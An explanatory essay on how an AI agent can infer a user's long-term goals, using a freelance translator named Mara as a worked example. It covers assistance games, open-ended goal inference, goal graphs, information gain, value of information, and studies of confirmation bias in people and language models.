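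The 2016 paper also proves that the robot needs to remember very little, because there is always a best pair of strategies for the human and the robot in which the robot's choices depend only on the current state and its probabilities for θ. In theory, then, Mara's agent could forget every conversation and keep only its three probabilities. This holds only if her goal never changes and is certain to be on the agent's list. The model also assumes that she knows her goal. Computing the best pair also requires assuming that somebody can program the human as well as the robot, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible.

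The computation is also very heavy, and for years researchers kept to games with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to house-building in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their assistant uses a neural network to predict which block the person wants in each position and what the person will do next, then plans by searching through possible moves. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The players were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would remove others like them.

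Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots discourages this kind of uncertainty. People rate single responses, so a confident answer now tends to score higher than a question that would help several turns later. Their assistant had an easier problem than Mara's agent in one respect. All the houses came from one dataset, and each player could see theirs as a transparent blueprint, whereas Mara may have no clear plan for her life.

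A person's goal can also change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the person's preference may differ from one round to the next. The paper gives the first provably efficient learning methods for such games and proves limits on how well an assistant can learn in some of these conditions. The person's preferences still come from a fixed, finite set.

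### When nobody can list the goals

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops the fixed set of goals. The paper is a revised version of *Open-Universe Assistance Games* and keeps that name for the model. It replaces the single goal θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation, and the reward is the number of current goals that the agent satisfies. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" when the agent asks. Once the right items are in the cart, the set no longer includes the goals they satisfy.

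No one can calculate exact probabilities over everything a person might say they want, so Ma and colleagues approximate them with a method called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue). It keeps several candidate lists of goals and works in rounds:

1. A language model reads the conversation and proposes new lists, which can include goals the person hasn't stated.
2. The model picks out lists that have become irrelevant, unreasonable or unsafe, and the program removes them. It also removes any list whose losses in the next step reach 5.
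3. The program samples 30% of the possible pairs of lists, and the model judges which list in each pair better represents what the person wants. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If the model finds both equally likely, each gets one win point, and if it finds both equally unlikely, each gets one loss point.
4. The program adds 1 to each list's wins and losses to get α and β, and uses them to form a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible value of the list's true win rate is. The mean is α/(α + β), and the variance shrinks as comparisons accumulate.
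5. If the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance at most 0.02, the agent may act on the list. It treats the remaining lists as uncertain and can ask about them.

A list that wins three comparisons outright and loses none passes, because it has α = 7 and β = 1, which give a mean of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012. A list with one outright loss would need eight wins to pass.

These thresholds look stricter than they are, because a win rate isn't the probability that a goal is right. If the model always chose the likelier of two lists, Mara's house would win every comparison even if its probability were only 0.5, and after three wins the agent could act on it without asking her anything. More comparisons also reduce the variance even when they all draw on the same conversation, so the program's confidence estimate can rise without new information from Mara. An agent advising on a contract would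 need the probabilities themselves.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. In part of the first two tests, both people and a language model rated the results. They compared the full method with a simpler version, in which the model only names the most likely list, and with an agent that had the whole conversation but didn't track goals.

| | Shopping carts, rated by people | Shopping carts, rated by a model | Robot's actions, rated by people | Robot's actions, rated by a model |
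|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal tracking | 65% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| GOOD, simpler version | 77% | 84% | 62% | 48% |
| GOOD, with comparisons | 75% | 82% | 63% | 76% |

According to the human raters, keeping an explicit list of goals helped in both settings. The comparisons and the Beta distribution hardly changed their scores, but made a large difference to the model judge's scores for the robot's actions. The reported correlation between human and model scores is 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot, but each figure is based on three pairs of averages, too few to show that a model can replace human raters.

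In a separate test, the researchers took 30 multiple-choice questions and treated the possible answers as goals. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking a model to name the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When a model had to write the candidates itself, and so might not include the right answer, pairwise comparison succeeded only 33% of the time, and no other method did much better. Exam questions differ from people's goals, but the result suggests that once an agent can compare hypotheses well, thinking of the right one becomes the harder part.

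The shoppers and householders in the main tests were also language models, each told to play a profile and not to reveal its preferences too quickly. One played Zoe, a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who loves lemon drizzle cake. GOOD had to uncover such preferences gradually, but they were fixed before the conversation started. The tests therefore didn't include anyone who was still making up their mind, although such people are a large part of why Ma and colleagues wanted an open-ended model. Each conversation was also capped at 30 rounds and concerned one task. The researchers make "no claims of optimality or convergence", and these tests do not show that the method would find a goal that a person pursues for years.

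### An answer that no hypothesis predicted

Suppose Mara replies to the contract question, "Yes, I want to stop work for a year and look after my father." Treating this as a plain "yes" would raise the probability of retraining to 0.59 but ignore most of what she said. Suppose the agent instead estimates the probability of the whole reply as 0.001 if she is saving for a house, 0.002 if she means to retrain and 0.001 if she wants an agency. Bayes' rule then gives the three hypotheses probabilities of 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. These look like ordinary probabilities, and retraining is still the most probable.

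The agent can spot a possible missing goal from the total it divided by, which was 0.0013 here and 0.41 for a plain "yes". Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 however badly every goal fits, so the final probabilities don't reveal a bad fit. A low total doesn't prove that a goal is missing, because almost any exact sentence is improbable, so the agent needs something to compare the total with.

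*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of GOOD, includes such a comparison. A language model plays a person with each goal in turn, and the probability it gives to the real person's words serves as P(answer | goal). For one more candidate, the "Unspecified Goal", the model plays a person with no stated goal. If this candidate predicts the words best, the program proposes new goals. In the paper's example, the list contains cocoa and noodles, and the person asks for "something refreshing". In Mara's case, the agent might estimate a 0.01 chance that a freelance translator with unknown goals would give her reply. That is five times the reply's highest probability under any goal on its list, so the list is probably missing a goal.

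Adding the extra candidate lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.2%. But the right answer was always on the list, so this test doesn't show whether the extra candidate ranks highest when it should. The later version of GOOD also keeps a default "other" goal, which the model can choose when no list seems likely.

The agent can now add H4, that Mara is saving for a year off to care for her father. It has to lower the probabilities of the other three goals to give H4 a starting probability, and it should check how well H4 explains what she did earlier. The reply that suggested H4 is weak support for it, because the agent wrote the hypothesis to fit the reply. To test H4, the agent would need to ask another question whose answer could count against it. Mara may also have misunderstood the first question or been thinking aloud, and until the agent knows,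 it should hold off on anything hard to undo. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make a similar point about their robot, which would typically lose confidence and not act if it saw a move that was very unlikely under every goal.

### Goals that serve or obstruct one another

H4 might not replace the other goals. Mara could be saving for a house and also want a year with her father. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) proposes recording such connections in a graph of a person's goals that AI systems can consult and the person can edit. The paper focuses on working life and argues for the idea without testing it.

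Each goal in the graph has answers to up to seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. The first five describe the goal, including what would count as success, who is responsible and any deadline. "Why" links the goal to a broader goal it serves, and "how" links it to the smaller goals that would achieve it. Mara's request for clients might have a "why" link to saving money, which would in turn have a "why" link to a house.

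The agent has to distinguish these links from rivalry between hypotheses. In Mara's example, exactly one of the three goals is hers, so evidence for retraining makes the house less likely. Evidence for one linked goal usually makes the other more likely. If she is saving for a house, she is more likely to want to be free of landlords. An agent that listed "wants a house" and "wants to be free of landlords" as rivals would become less sure about the house every time she complained about her landlord.

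Mara can also have two goals that conflict. Molinaro and colleagues use the psychological term "counterfinality" for when an action advances one goal and impedes another. If Mara wants to build an agency and has promised her father every Wednesday, the promise makes the agency harder to build but is at most weak evidence that she doesn't want one. An agent that treated these conflicting goals as rival hypotheses would drop a goal she still has, when she may need help fitting it around her Wednesdays. If it instead treated rival hypotheses as goals she holds together, it would divide her savings between a house and a course she has never considered.

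If she might have two of the goals at once, the agent can make each combination a hypothesis: house only, retraining only, or both. These hypotheses are rivals again because only one can be true, and their probabilities add up to 1. GOOD does something similar by comparing whole lists of goals. The Microsoft graph marks some goals as provisional but doesn't give them probabilities, so an agent would have to add them.

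The graph would also record whether the person is still pursuing, has completed or has abandoned each goal, and how the entry has changed. An agent that kept only its latest probabilities couldn't tell whether Mara had stopped wanting an agency in June or had never wanted one. If she changed her mind, its earlier advice may have been good, but if she never wanted an agency, it has been misreading her and should check what else it inferred from the same evidence.

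Finally, the graph records who supplied each goal. Molinaro and colleagues point out that most of an agent's evidence, such as documents and messages, is about the past, while a goal is something the person wants to bring about. They therefore want inferred goals to remain candidates that the person can revise. The graph would show that Mara supplied "find more clients" and the agent supplied "save for a house". If she knowingly confirms the house goal, it becomes an endorsed goal, but the record should still show that the agent suggested it, in case she was undecided at the time.

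## Writing a question that could prove a hypothesis wrong

Mara's agent can test its three hypotheses by asking her questions, but most of the questions that come to mind first would get the same answer whichever goal she has. For example, nearly everyone would say yes to "Is financial security important to you?", whether they were saving for a house, a course or the first year of a business.

The agent can find a better question by working backwards from its hypotheses:

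1. State what each hypothesis predicts that Mara would say or do.
2. Find a situation where the predictions differ.
3. Ask about that situation.
4. Write down beforehand which answer would count against the favourite, and how strongly.

The first two steps might produce a table like this:

| Situation | House | Retraining | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client offers a higher rate | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
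| A client offers a well-paid two-year contract with no free weekdays | Probably accepts | Probably refuses | Slightly more likely to refuse |
| A client has twice as much text as she can translate | Takes half | Takes half | Takes it all and finds help |

Asking Mara about the higher rate would be useless because her answer wouldn't separate the hypotheses. Her answer about the two-year contract would distinguish the house from retraining, and her answer about the oversized job would distinguish the agency from both. The agent should ask about the contract first because the house is currently the leading hypothesis. If Mara says she would refuse the contract, retraining and the agency become the two leading hypotheses, and the agent should ask about the oversized job next.

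For the last step, the agent could write, "If she would refuse, the probability of the house hypothesis falls from 0.5 to 0.12." If no answer Mara might plausibly give would lower the probability like this, the question doesn't test the hypothesis. The answer has to be plausible because some questions only seem to test a hypothesis. A yes to "Would you turn down a free house?" could disprove the house hypothesis, but hardly anyone would say yes.

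The contract question also has a weakness. Mara might refuse because two years is too long, regardless of how the contract would affect her weekdays. The agent would learn more by asking her reason for refusing, or by asking about a six-month contract with the same hours.

### Four forms of question

The contract question makes Mara choose between things she wants. She can truthfully say she wants money, free time and independence, so the agent learns little until she has to give up one for another.

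The agent could also ask Mara for a counterexample: "Have you ever turned down a well-paid job, or wished you had?" Someone saving for a house should have few such stories. The question is about real events, and Mara chooses the example, so she may mention a job the agent never saw. A clear story about refusing good money to keep her Tuesdays free would be substantial evidence against the house hypothesis. If she can't think of an example, that would be only weak evidence for it, because people forget.

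The agent may be able to test its hypotheses by predicting Mara's next choice, without asking about her goals. Suppose a bank offers her full-time work until the spring, and a publisher offers less money for work she can do at weekends. Before she decides, the agent records that it expects her to prefer the bank if she is saving for a house and the publisher if she wants to retrain. It should not tell her the prediction, since that could influence her. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a similar comparison to evaluate two models of a person's preferences. Participants rate one prediction from each model, and the researchers choose cases where the models disagree.

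Finally, the agent can offer a choice between two stated goals: "If you had the money in two years, would you rather spend it on a house or on training for another profession?" This is the most direct form and the easiest to get wrong. The question leaves out the agency and any goal the agent hasn't thought of, so the agent should add "or something else". If Mara is undecided, she may still pick one of the agent's suggestions. This form is safer once other evidence has narrowed the list of possible goals.

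### Measuring what an answer could tell

Information gain puts a number on the difference between a good question and a poor one. It is the expected fall in uncertainty over the hypotheses from hearing the answer:

information gain = H(goal) − Σ P(answer) × H(goal | answer)

The sum runs over the possible answers. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The agent calculates it from its probabilities p as −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy is 0 when one goal is certain and 1.585 when three goals are equally likely. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Mara's agent starts at 1.485 bits.

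To evaluate the weekday question, the agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate its probabilities after each possible answer, then averages the entropies of the two sets, weighted by how likely each answer is. For the question about financial security, it estimates the chance of a "yes" at 0.95 if she is saving for a house, 0.95 if she wants to retrain and 0.90 if she wants an agency.

| | Free weekdays | Financial security |
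|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of "yes" | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Entropy after "yes" | 1.341 | 1.476 |
| Entropy after "no" | 1.024 | 1.555 |
| Expected entropy | 1.154 | 1.481 |
| Information gain | 0.331 | 0.005 |

The weekday question yields about 0.33 bits on average, roughly seventy times as much as the other question, which yields about 0.005. A yes-or-no question can yield at most 1 bit on average. A single answer can leave the agent less certain than before. This would happen if Mara said that financial security did not matter to her, because the house would lose some of its lead over the other hypotheses. Averaged over all the possible answers, though, a question never increases the agent's uncertainty.

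People seem to recognise how well a question narrows down the remaining candidates. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When* (2026) paired questions that two language models had asked at the same point in a conversation. A human judge, who didn't know which model had written which question, preferred the one with the higher normalised expected information gain in 153 of 200 pairs. Expected information gain tracks this narrowing, but not everything that makes a question good.

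Mara may not answer. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) accounts for the chance of getting a response. If Mara had a 50% chance of ignoring the weekday question, and her silence revealed nothing, the question's expected information gain would fall to about 0.17 bits. Information gain also doesn't account for whether the answer would change the agent's advice, which value of information does consider.

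### Why people ask the wrong questions

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but the students had to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each. Wason told them whether each set fitted and asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

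Six students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. Nearly all the wrong rules were too specific, such as "numbers that go up by two". A student with that rule in mind might try 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18, hear each time that the numbers fitted the real rule, and become more confident. Only a set that broke the student's own rule, such as 1, 18, 23, could reveal the mistake.

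For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that conflicted with the student's stated reasons by the number that agreed with them. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for those who announced a wrong rule. The six also tried more sets before announcing a rule, an average of 8 compared with fewer than 4.

Even after Wason rejected a rule, the next set of numbers students tried fitted that same rule more than half the time. Some students just reworded the rejected rule. One said that the middle number was the average of the other two, then proposed the equivalent rule that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two. An agent would make this mistake if it responded to Mara refusing the contract by replacing "she is saving for a house" with "she wants a place of her own".

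*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) showed that looking for cases that don't fit your guess is only sometimes a good strategy, though people often take that lesson from Wason's result. In a positive test, you try a case you expect to fit, and in a negative test, you try one you expect not to. In Wason's puzzle, a positive test of "goes up by two" could never fail, because every set that goes up by two also fits the true rule, "increasing order". But if the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", 1, 3, 5 would have been a positive test of the same guess, and it would have failed.

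What matters, they argue, is to test the cases most likely to prove the guess wrong. Which cases those are depends on how the guess relates to the truth. To apply this to Mara, suppose the agent thinks she would welcome any well-paid contract and no other work:

| What she would really welcome | The agent's guess is | A question that could expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Only well-paid contracts that leave weekdays free | Too broad | About a job it expects her to accept |
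| Any work that brings in money, well paid or not | Too narrow | About a job it expects her to refuse |
| Large projects she can share with others, at any rate of pay | Partly right | Either kind |

The weekday question is a positive test of the house hypothesis, because it asks about a job that someone saving for a house would probably take, but the answer can still refute the hypothesis. The question about financial security is also a positive test, and it fails only because all three hypotheses predict the same answer.

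Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to reveal a mistake when nobody knows how the guess relates to the truth. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property in question, and suppose the guess covers about the same share. Then:

chance that a positive test refutes the guess ÷ chance that a negative test does = (1 − p) ÷ p

If Mara would welcome one in ten of all possible jobs, a question about a job the agent expects her to want is nine times as likely to expose an error as a question about a job it expects her not to want. Negative tests would have the agent search through many jobs it thinks she would hate to find the few she would like. Positive tests are therefore usually the sensible default for questions about particular offers.

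The situation in Wason's puzzle is more likely to arise when the agent tries to infer a broader aim from a project, because it starts from specific requests and its first guess may well be too narrow. Suppose Mara is saving for a house as one part of making her life secure. Everything she does for the house also serves security, so asking more questions about deposits and mortgages would not reveal the larger aim. The agent needs to ask about a case where the house gives her no reason to act, such as "If you already owned a house, would you still want more clients?" If the house were her only reason for wanting them, she should say no.

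Mara's answers will also be less reliable than Wason's feedback. Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to such cases, where no single answer is conclusive and a confirming answer is informative too. They show that confirming and disconfirming answers contribute equally to the expected change in belief. In Mara's case, a "no" can support the house hypothesis only because a "yes" would count against it. There is a 0.41 chance of a "yes", which would lower the probability of the house hypothesis by 0.38, and a 0.59 chance of a "no", which would raise it by 0.26. Multiplying each change by its chance gives about 0.155 both times.

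Their article also reviews experiments in which participants had to find out whether someone was an extrovert. Participants often chose questions like "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Introverts can answer that as well as extroverts can, so the answer does little to tell them apart, and the question can also prompt the person to act like an extrovert. A neutral question about career goals could have told participants more. In later studies, participants generally chose more informative questions when these were available, though they still preferred ones where a "yes" would support their guess.

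### Whether language models look for evidence against their guesses

Two studies from 2026 adapted Wason's puzzle for language models. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven set-ups, counting three Qwen3 models twice because each was run with and without step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Every game began with three numbers that fitted the hidden rule and three other rules. The model guessed the rule, proposed a new set of numbers, was told whether the set fitted the hidden rule, and guessed again, for up to 45 rounds.

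When the models received no special instructions, their success rates over 80 games ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven configurations proposed more sets that fitted their current guess than sets that conflicted with it, and the ratio of conflicting to fitting sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Configurations with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

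The researchers then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the model picks a property of its last set of numbers and builds a new set with the opposite property. In Dual-Goal, the model looks for two rules at once, one for sets labelled DAX and one for all other sets, labelled MED. Klayman and Ha explain that this labelling helps people because they still test cases they expect to fit, but they do so for both rules and therefore also explore what lies outside their first guess.

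Averaging the published results for each set-up shows where the remedies worked:

| Average success | No remedy | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups that reason before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues summarise the effect as a rise from 42% to 56%, but that figure fits only the models that reason before answering. For models that answer directly, Think-in-Opposites helped a little and Dual-Goal made results worse. Success also doesn't always rise with the ratio of conflicting to fitting tests. Switching on reasoning in the largest Qwen3 model raised its success from 33% to 41%, even though this ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A model can evidently also improve by guessing better or using feedback better.

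They also trained Qwen3 models on tests that a model had produced under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, so that the trained models would test this way without the instruction. The smallest model almost tripled its success on number rules when trained on a larger model's tests. Models trained on their own tests improved at a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, though less than when they received the instruction for that puzzle directly. The small model also became better at correcting its mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of a set of competition problems, up from 33%. The larger model's gains in mathematics were too small to be conclusive.

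*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced numbers with words. A model might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and have to discover that the hidden category is "animal". Since all three are vertebrates, its first guess is likely to be too narrow. If it guessed "vertebrate", every set of vertebrates it proposed would conform, but a set of insects would also conform and so reveal the mistake. Each of 12 models played 100 games of up to 20 turns.

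GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75% of its games and GPT-5-Nano in 12%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%. Of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, 27% were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across all 12 models, those with a higher share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (a rank correlation of −0.78).

That correlation partly reflects the design, because Bertolazzi and colleagues built the games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow. Following Klayman and Ha's point, they had another model classify how each guess related to the hidden category. For almost all the models, the guess was too narrow in more than half the turns. They also found a failure that negative testing alone wouldn't fix. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about the spelling of the words,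 such as "all items start with the letter a". The study didn't test any remedies.

Newer models still have this problem. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave an agent a hypothesis before it searched a set of documents with balanced evidence for a right and a wrong answer. A wrong hypothesis lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points. With GPT-5.6 Luna, much of this drop came from the search itself. The agent opened fewer relevant sources, mainly because its queries no longer found them. When the hypothesis came from the user, the agent may have trusted the user, so confirmation bias may not explain the whole effect.

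Of the three experiments, this one is closest to what a personal agent does. If Mara's agent already favours the house hypothesis, it may search her emails for "mortgage" and "deposit", find a few messages, and never search for "course" or "tuition". It can guard against this by running the searches that each rival hypothesis suggests before it reads any of the results.

The puzzles are a weaker guide to questioning people. A hidden rule stays the same however often a model tests it, the feedback is nearly always right, and a model can run 45 tests without trying anyone's patience. Mara may still be forming her goal, may misjudge what she would do, and may tire of the subject after three questions. The puzzles also reward an exact answer, while her agent only has to be right enough to give good advice. So we can't use these success rates to predict how often an agent would misread a person.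 The studies still give good reason to expect that an agent left to itself will favour questions that suit its current guess. Instructing it to consider the opposite is easy to try.

### Letting the model choose the question

Language models were already writing useful questions about people's preferences in 2023. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an approach called generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes, then predicted their judgements on new cases. The questions covered which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some of the 388 participants instead wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples.

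The researchers had GPT-4 invent specific cases for people to judge, ask them yes-or-no questions, or ask them open-ended ones. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the participants' own written descriptions in every setting, although the difference for moral judgements was not statistically conclusive. Across all three kinds of question, questioning did better in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed also counted. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less.

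Specific cases are useful because a general statement of what somebody wants can leave out exceptions that they recognise as soon as they see one. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Mara might likewise say that she takes any work that pays, and only realise that there are exceptions when she hears about the two-year contract.

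GATE left the choice of question to GPT-4's judgement. It had no explicit list of hypotheses and didn't calculate what an answer would be worth. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, added both. The first part of the name stands for Bayesian experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing the most informative experiment. Before each question, the program does the following:

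1. A language model proposes a varied set of hypotheses.
2. The model checks each one against all the earlier answers, and the program removes any that make an earlier answer too unlikely. It gives the rest equal probabilities.
3. The model writes several candidate questions with a fixed choice of answers.
4. For each hypothesis and question, the model estimates how likely each answer would be.
5. The program calculates the expected information gain and asks the question with the highest value.

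The calculation uses a rearranged version of the formula:

information gain = H(answer) − Σ P(goal) × H(answer | goal)

The first term measures how unsure the agent is about what the person will say, and the second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the goal. For Mara's weekday question, these are 0.976 and 0.645 bits, so the difference is again 0.331 bits. A useful question has a high first term and a low second one. The agent may have no idea which ice cream somebody likes, but knowing their taste in films wouldn't make it any less unsure, so asking about ice cream reveals nothing about films. Several earlier methods left out the second term and would have scored that question highly.

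Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on the game of 20 Questions, with six language models and 100 targets in each of three categories. A second model supplied the answers. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask informative questions. The results for GPT-4o show which parts of the method mattered:

| GPT-4o's success rate | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
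|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks whatever it thinks best | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model picks from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Program picks the question that splits the hypotheses most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Having good candidates helped, but GPT-4o was much worse than the calculation at picking the best one. Checking hypotheses against earlier answers mattered even more. Without that check, the model kept proposing hypotheses that the conversation had already ruled out, and the program chose questions to distinguish between them. An agent could fail in the same way even with a complete record of what Mara has said, because it may still propose hypotheses that don't fit the record.

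A second test was closer to finding out what a person wants. The program asked five multiple-choice questions about films and then recommended ten. Neither test involved real people; in this one, a model played 200 users based on written profiles and rated the recommendations. BED-LLM's recommendations were rated higher than those of the simpler methods, but its advantage was smaller than in 20 Questions, where the target is definite and most questions have clear answers. A long-term goal is more like a taste in films, since it is less definite and fewer questions about it have clear answers.

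An agent would have to change the method before using it to infer goals. Equal probabilities suit a game in which nothing is known at the start, but Mara's agent has reasons for its 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing hypotheses is also riskier with people. Someone who is saving for a house has a 0.1 chance of refusing the contract, so if the program's cut-off were 0.2, a refusal would eliminate the house hypothesis. The agent should use the calculation to choose its question and Bayes' rule to interpret the reply.

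## Choosing whether to ask, observe or act

A question may not be worth asking even if an agent would learn a lot about a person's goal from the answer. The answer may not change the agent's advice, and the person has to stop what they are doing to respond. The agent might also learn the same thing by waiting, showing its work, or trying something small.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better a choice the agent can expect to make with an answer than without one. Mara's agent is still choosing between the two-year contract, with an expected worth of 2, and more short jobs, with an expected worth of 3. Without asking anything, it chooses the short jobs.

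Now suppose it first asks whether she would refuse a well-paid contract that left her no free weekdays.

- There is a 0.41 chance that she says "yes". Retraining becomes the most likely goal, the contract's expected worth falls to −4.6, and the agent stays with the short jobs, worth 3.
- There is a 0.59 chance that she says "no". The house becomes more likely, the contract's expected worth rises to 6.61, and the agent goes for the contract.

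The expected result is now 0.41 × 3 + 0.59 × 6.61 = 5.13. Asking therefore adds 5.13 − 3 = 2.13, minus the burden of interrupting her. All of the gain comes from the cases where she answers "no", because after a "yes" the agent does what it would have done anyway.

The vague question about financial security is worth nothing because the answer wouldn't change the agent's decision. The question about a job with twice as much text as Mara can translate is also worth nothing, even if her answer would settle for certain whether she wants an agency. That answer would give the agent more than twice as much information as the weekday question, but the agent would choose the short jobs either way, because the contract is worth 0 if she wants an agency and has an expected worth of only 2.5 if she doesn't.

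| Question | Information gain | Contract's expected worth after "yes" / "no" | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you refuse a contract with no free weekdays? | 0.33 bits | −4.6 / 6.6 | 2.13 |
| Would you take the oversized job and find help? | 0.72 bits | 0 / 2.5 | 0 |
| Is financial security important to you? | 0.005 bits | 2.0 / 1.7 | 0 |

The agent can also work out the most that any question about Mara's goal could be worth. If it knew her goal, it would choose the contract for the house and the short jobs for the other two goals, with an expected result of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. This is 3.5 more than it expects without asking, so no question about her goal can be worth more than 3.5 for this decision.

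*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned this calculation into a procedure for language models. The model writes a few multiple-choice questions, estimates how likely each answer is, and works out how good its best action would be after each one. It then calculates how much each question would improve on acting now, on average, and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. The model asks the best question if the result is above zero, and otherwise acts. The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model reaches a set confidence, such as 90%, but that rule doesn't account for the stakes. In one of the paper's tests, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, so the same uncertainty justified more questions for the diagnosis.

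Across four kinds of task and several penalties for asking a question, the procedure matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives' thresholds for each task. However, the penalty must be measured on the same scale as the outcome. The researchers could set it themselves, but nobody knows how much a minute of Mara's attention is worth relative to a good contract.

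An agent can apply the same idea without numbers. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, keeps a question only if different answers would lead to programs that behave differently. Mara's agent could plan what it would do after each answer and drop the question if the plans are the same.

### Answers that pay off later

The answer to the oversized-job question doesn't help choose between the contract and short jobs, but it could help with Mara's later decisions. In an example from Wang and colleagues, asking about a preference carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing it improves each task that uses it by 0.05. If the agent counts only the current task, asking always produces a net loss of 0.10. Over four tasks that use the preference, the improvement totals 0.20, for a net gain of 0.05.

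Wang and colleagues tested a method that counts an answer's later uses on 180 simulated users of a web agent. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences that were worth asking about and fit within the agent's question budget were worth asking about only because the answers would be reused. A method that considered only the current task obtained 5.1% of these preferences, and theirs obtained 80.3%. That was probably too many, since a planner that knew the hidden answers and the future tasks obtained only 44.9% and achieved better results overall.

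Over ten tasks, after subtracting a penalty for asking questions, their method scored 6.76 and the current-task method scored 6.66, a difference that was not statistically conclusive. An agent that asked nothing scored 6.29, and one that asked about everything scored only 4.92, so a long questionnaire on Mara's first day would be a poor way to learn her goals.

The planner also never needed to ask before the first task for which the answer mattered. An agent can therefore usually wait to ask about a goal until it becomes relevant, provided that it then considers how useful the answer will be for later tasks too. This works only if the person is available to answer. If the agent will be handling Mara's email while she is on a plane, it has to ask her beforehand.

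Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, studied that situation with a benchmark called ATRBench (ATR stands for Ask-to-Remember). They define the value of a way of asking, π, as

V(π) = E[U(τ; I\*, π)] − C(π)

Here τ is a future task, I\* is what the person really prefers, U is how well the agent does on the task, and C is the cost of its questions. The expectation is over tasks that may never come up, so the agent asks questions now without being sure they will help later.

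The benchmark has 20 simulated people with 284 hidden standing rules in total, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. Each rule goes against what a helpful agent would otherwise do. The agent first works through everyday tasks with the person, about 28 sessions on average, and may ask any question. The person never volunteers a rule but reveals it if asked a matching question. Then the person goes offline, and the agent faces one new task for each rule. It passes only if its first relevant decision follows the rule, since nobody is there to correct a mistake. Wu and colleagues ran eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, under four conditions.

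| Condition | Accuracy on the later tasks, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Default, with no mention of standing rules | 15.0–23.7% |
| Prompted: the agent learns what a standing rule is and that it may ask | 13.3–32.0% |
| Forced: the agent must ask about a rule in every session | 18.2–32.1% |
| The agent receives the relevant rule | 82.5–96.7% |

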